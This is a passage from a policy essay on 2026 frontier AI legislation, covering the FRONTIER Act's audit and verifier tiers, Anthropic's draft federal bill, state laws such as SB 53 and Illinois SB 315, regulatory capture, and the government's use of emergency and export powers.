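Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary European Code. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties. Companies that sign send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and are allowed to publish only a summary. That may be why Mistral, which signed, still had no published framework in July 2026.

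These laws seem to have prompted some companies to act when public grading hadn't. The Future of Life Institute noted that five American developers published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. But a revenue threshold can miss a developer that gives its model away, and that developer may matter most for practices that work only as well as the least careful developer follows them.

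### Audits follow a different path

Under a framework law, the public mostly learns what a company intends to do. Someone has to inspect the company's internal practices to find out whether it does what it said.

In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which imposes duties like those in California and New York and adds independent audits. Two California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. In its original 2025 version, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify that AI models were safe. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

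Illinois legislators acted months before Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in embedded evaluators, without waiting for the practice to become common. They had some evidence that it was feasible, because METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. On 15 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed the audit requirement in a federal bill. It was the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

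### The FRONTIER Act

That bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that would override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. In June they released a 269-page draft. It appears to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper's analysis in Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Obernolte introduced the draft's safety provisions as a separate bill on 23 July.

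The bill has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government; normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
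| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million per day. For a company as rich as Anthropic, the threat of a court order would probably matter more than the fine.

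The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The verifier instead judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. The bill would also have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would stop companies from writing empty ones.

The bill treats precautions as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring society $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Most people would probably want a stricter limit, and nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well.

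Verifiers would have stronger rights than METR's staff have at Anthropic. They would see unredacted records and send their reports to the government and the company at the same time. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the developer would still choose its verifier and could look for a lenient one. The main protection is that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that missed a serious failure.

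The text has some gaps. Very large developers don't need a verifier until a year after the government first licenses one that can take on the work, so an administration that disliked the requirement could delay it by issuing licences slowly. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computing power.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targeted laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill's block has no end date. It also has no delayed start, so state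 duties could lapse as soon as the bill became law, up to a year before the federal ones began.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill turns the company's June policy proposals into legislation. Those proposals cover companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

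| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies a halt | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Sources of that harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone; a model evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model evading control |
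| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who pays evaluators | The developer; an auditor's pay can't depend on the result | The developer, and pay can't depend on the result |
| State laws overridden | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

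The two bills differ most on who can halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It generally couldn't go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

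Anthropic's version would protect a company from an official with a grudge, but a judge would have to understand the evidence and rule while the danger grew. Judges in other fields issue emergency orders within hours, so the delay might be short, but it would be longer if the company disputed the evidence, as it probably would.

The government would find either power hard to use in the grey zone Karnofsky describes, because it probably could not prove that such an uncertain risk was imminent. It would therefore have to rely mostly on routine audits.

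Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable," according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. He said it was more than other frontier labs had done but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Do companies write themselves a low ceiling?

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation in its own favour. Companies that write the first draft of a law could do this by asking only for what they already do, or by setting requirements that small rivals can't afford to meet.

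Small rivals don't seem to have much to fear from these bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it targets a handful of companies and not startups. The bills' thresholds support this claim. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would add about 1.5% to the AI spending of the smallest company that needed one, but only 0.05% for a company spending $10 billion a year.

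More evidence points to a low ceiling. SB 53 largely turned existing practice into law, and both federal proposals reuse its definition of a catastrophe as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A number in an early law can last a long time because later drafters copy it.

Companies wrote several of these early texts. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a federal blueprint on 2 June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Eight days later, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), in which it admitted it was more confident about some parts than others.

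Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. In 2024, it asked California to weaken SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, by removing most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. It got some of the changes it wanted and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which passed a year later, gave the state no power to stop a dangerous model.

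In 2025, Anthropic lobbied Congress against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The lobbying irritated White House officials, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. A company that wanted only weak rules would have welcomed the measure. In June 2026, Anthropic again urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Four months later, its own draft of a federal law would have overridden some state laws. These positions are consistent only if the draft is rigorous enough to replace those laws, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of whether it is.

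Anthropic may also have delayed a bill on catastrophic risk. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were close to proposing it in October when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to unnamed sources in a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk (2026) relayed. It isn't clear which side wanted more regulation, but a company that the bill would regulate seems to have had a lot of influence over its timing.

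The reply to these objections is that legislators need tested practices to copy, and many can be tested only by companies that train frontier models. If legislators had copied Anthropic's first policy, for example, they might have written into law the three-month testing interval that the company later abandoned as too short. But Anthropic was judging a rule that applied to itself, and a regulator with its own experts could have checked that judgement.

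Laws can also go further than companies' drafts. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers and emergency orders go well beyond what any company has volunteered. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. That bill may never pass, but it shows that legislators can write rules without copying a company's practice. A company's draft is most dangerous when legislators have no staff who can tell what it leaves out.

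### After the November elections

No federal frontier AI law had passed by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

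Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

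If a federal law overrode only weaker state laws, California could still demand more than Congress did, which would address much of the worry that federal law would cap safety requirements at a low level. But it would also give up the prospect of a single set of rules, which is what attracts many companies and Republicans to a federal law.

President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the votes of at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and any of them could copy an existing law.

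In the same elections, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a U.S. House seat from California. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

### The government as overseer

All these laws assume a government that wants to make AI safer and uses its powers fairly. The Trump administration's record in 2026 gives reasons to doubt both.

In February, the government stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The government has good reason not to let a supplier decide how the military operates. But it punished a company for keeping a safeguard, and rivals could conclude that they would lose contracts if they did the same.

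The courts have so far disagreed about the label, but some members of Congress sided with the company. Senator Adam Schiff began working on a bill to put Anthropic's limits into law, and Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced one to restrict the Defense Department's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Verge (2026). Here, too, a company's voluntary rule became a model for legislation, though this legislation would bind the government.

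Anthropic asked Congress on 10 June to give the government power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic halted access to both models and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports.

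The government could therefore already stop a frontier model within a day. It did so with export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals and don't require anyone to assess whether a model is safe for Americans to use. This may explain why Anthropic's draft makes a judge the only federal official who can suspend a model.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which applies even to the president, but it covers only actions based largely on an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from China, could probably still use export controls.

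An administration can also do too little. The White House has mostly relied on voluntary pledges, including the September accord, and Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces". He has also tried to stop states from regulating AI where the federal government has not. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too onerous.

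Either federal bill would give the Commerce Department most of the power. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a chip-smuggling case. The department says it followed proper procedure. Even if the investigation finds nothing, a secretary with ties to the industry would be a poor choice to decide alone whether a model is too dangerous.

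The FRONTIER Act does more to prevent overuse of the emergency power than to ensure its use, because a company can challenge an order but nobody can force the Secretary to issue one. State attorneys general who opt in could partly remedy this by suing a developer that skipped its audit, even if the federal government did nothing. But if the federal attorney general filed a case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, and an administration friendly to the developer could then settle for very little.
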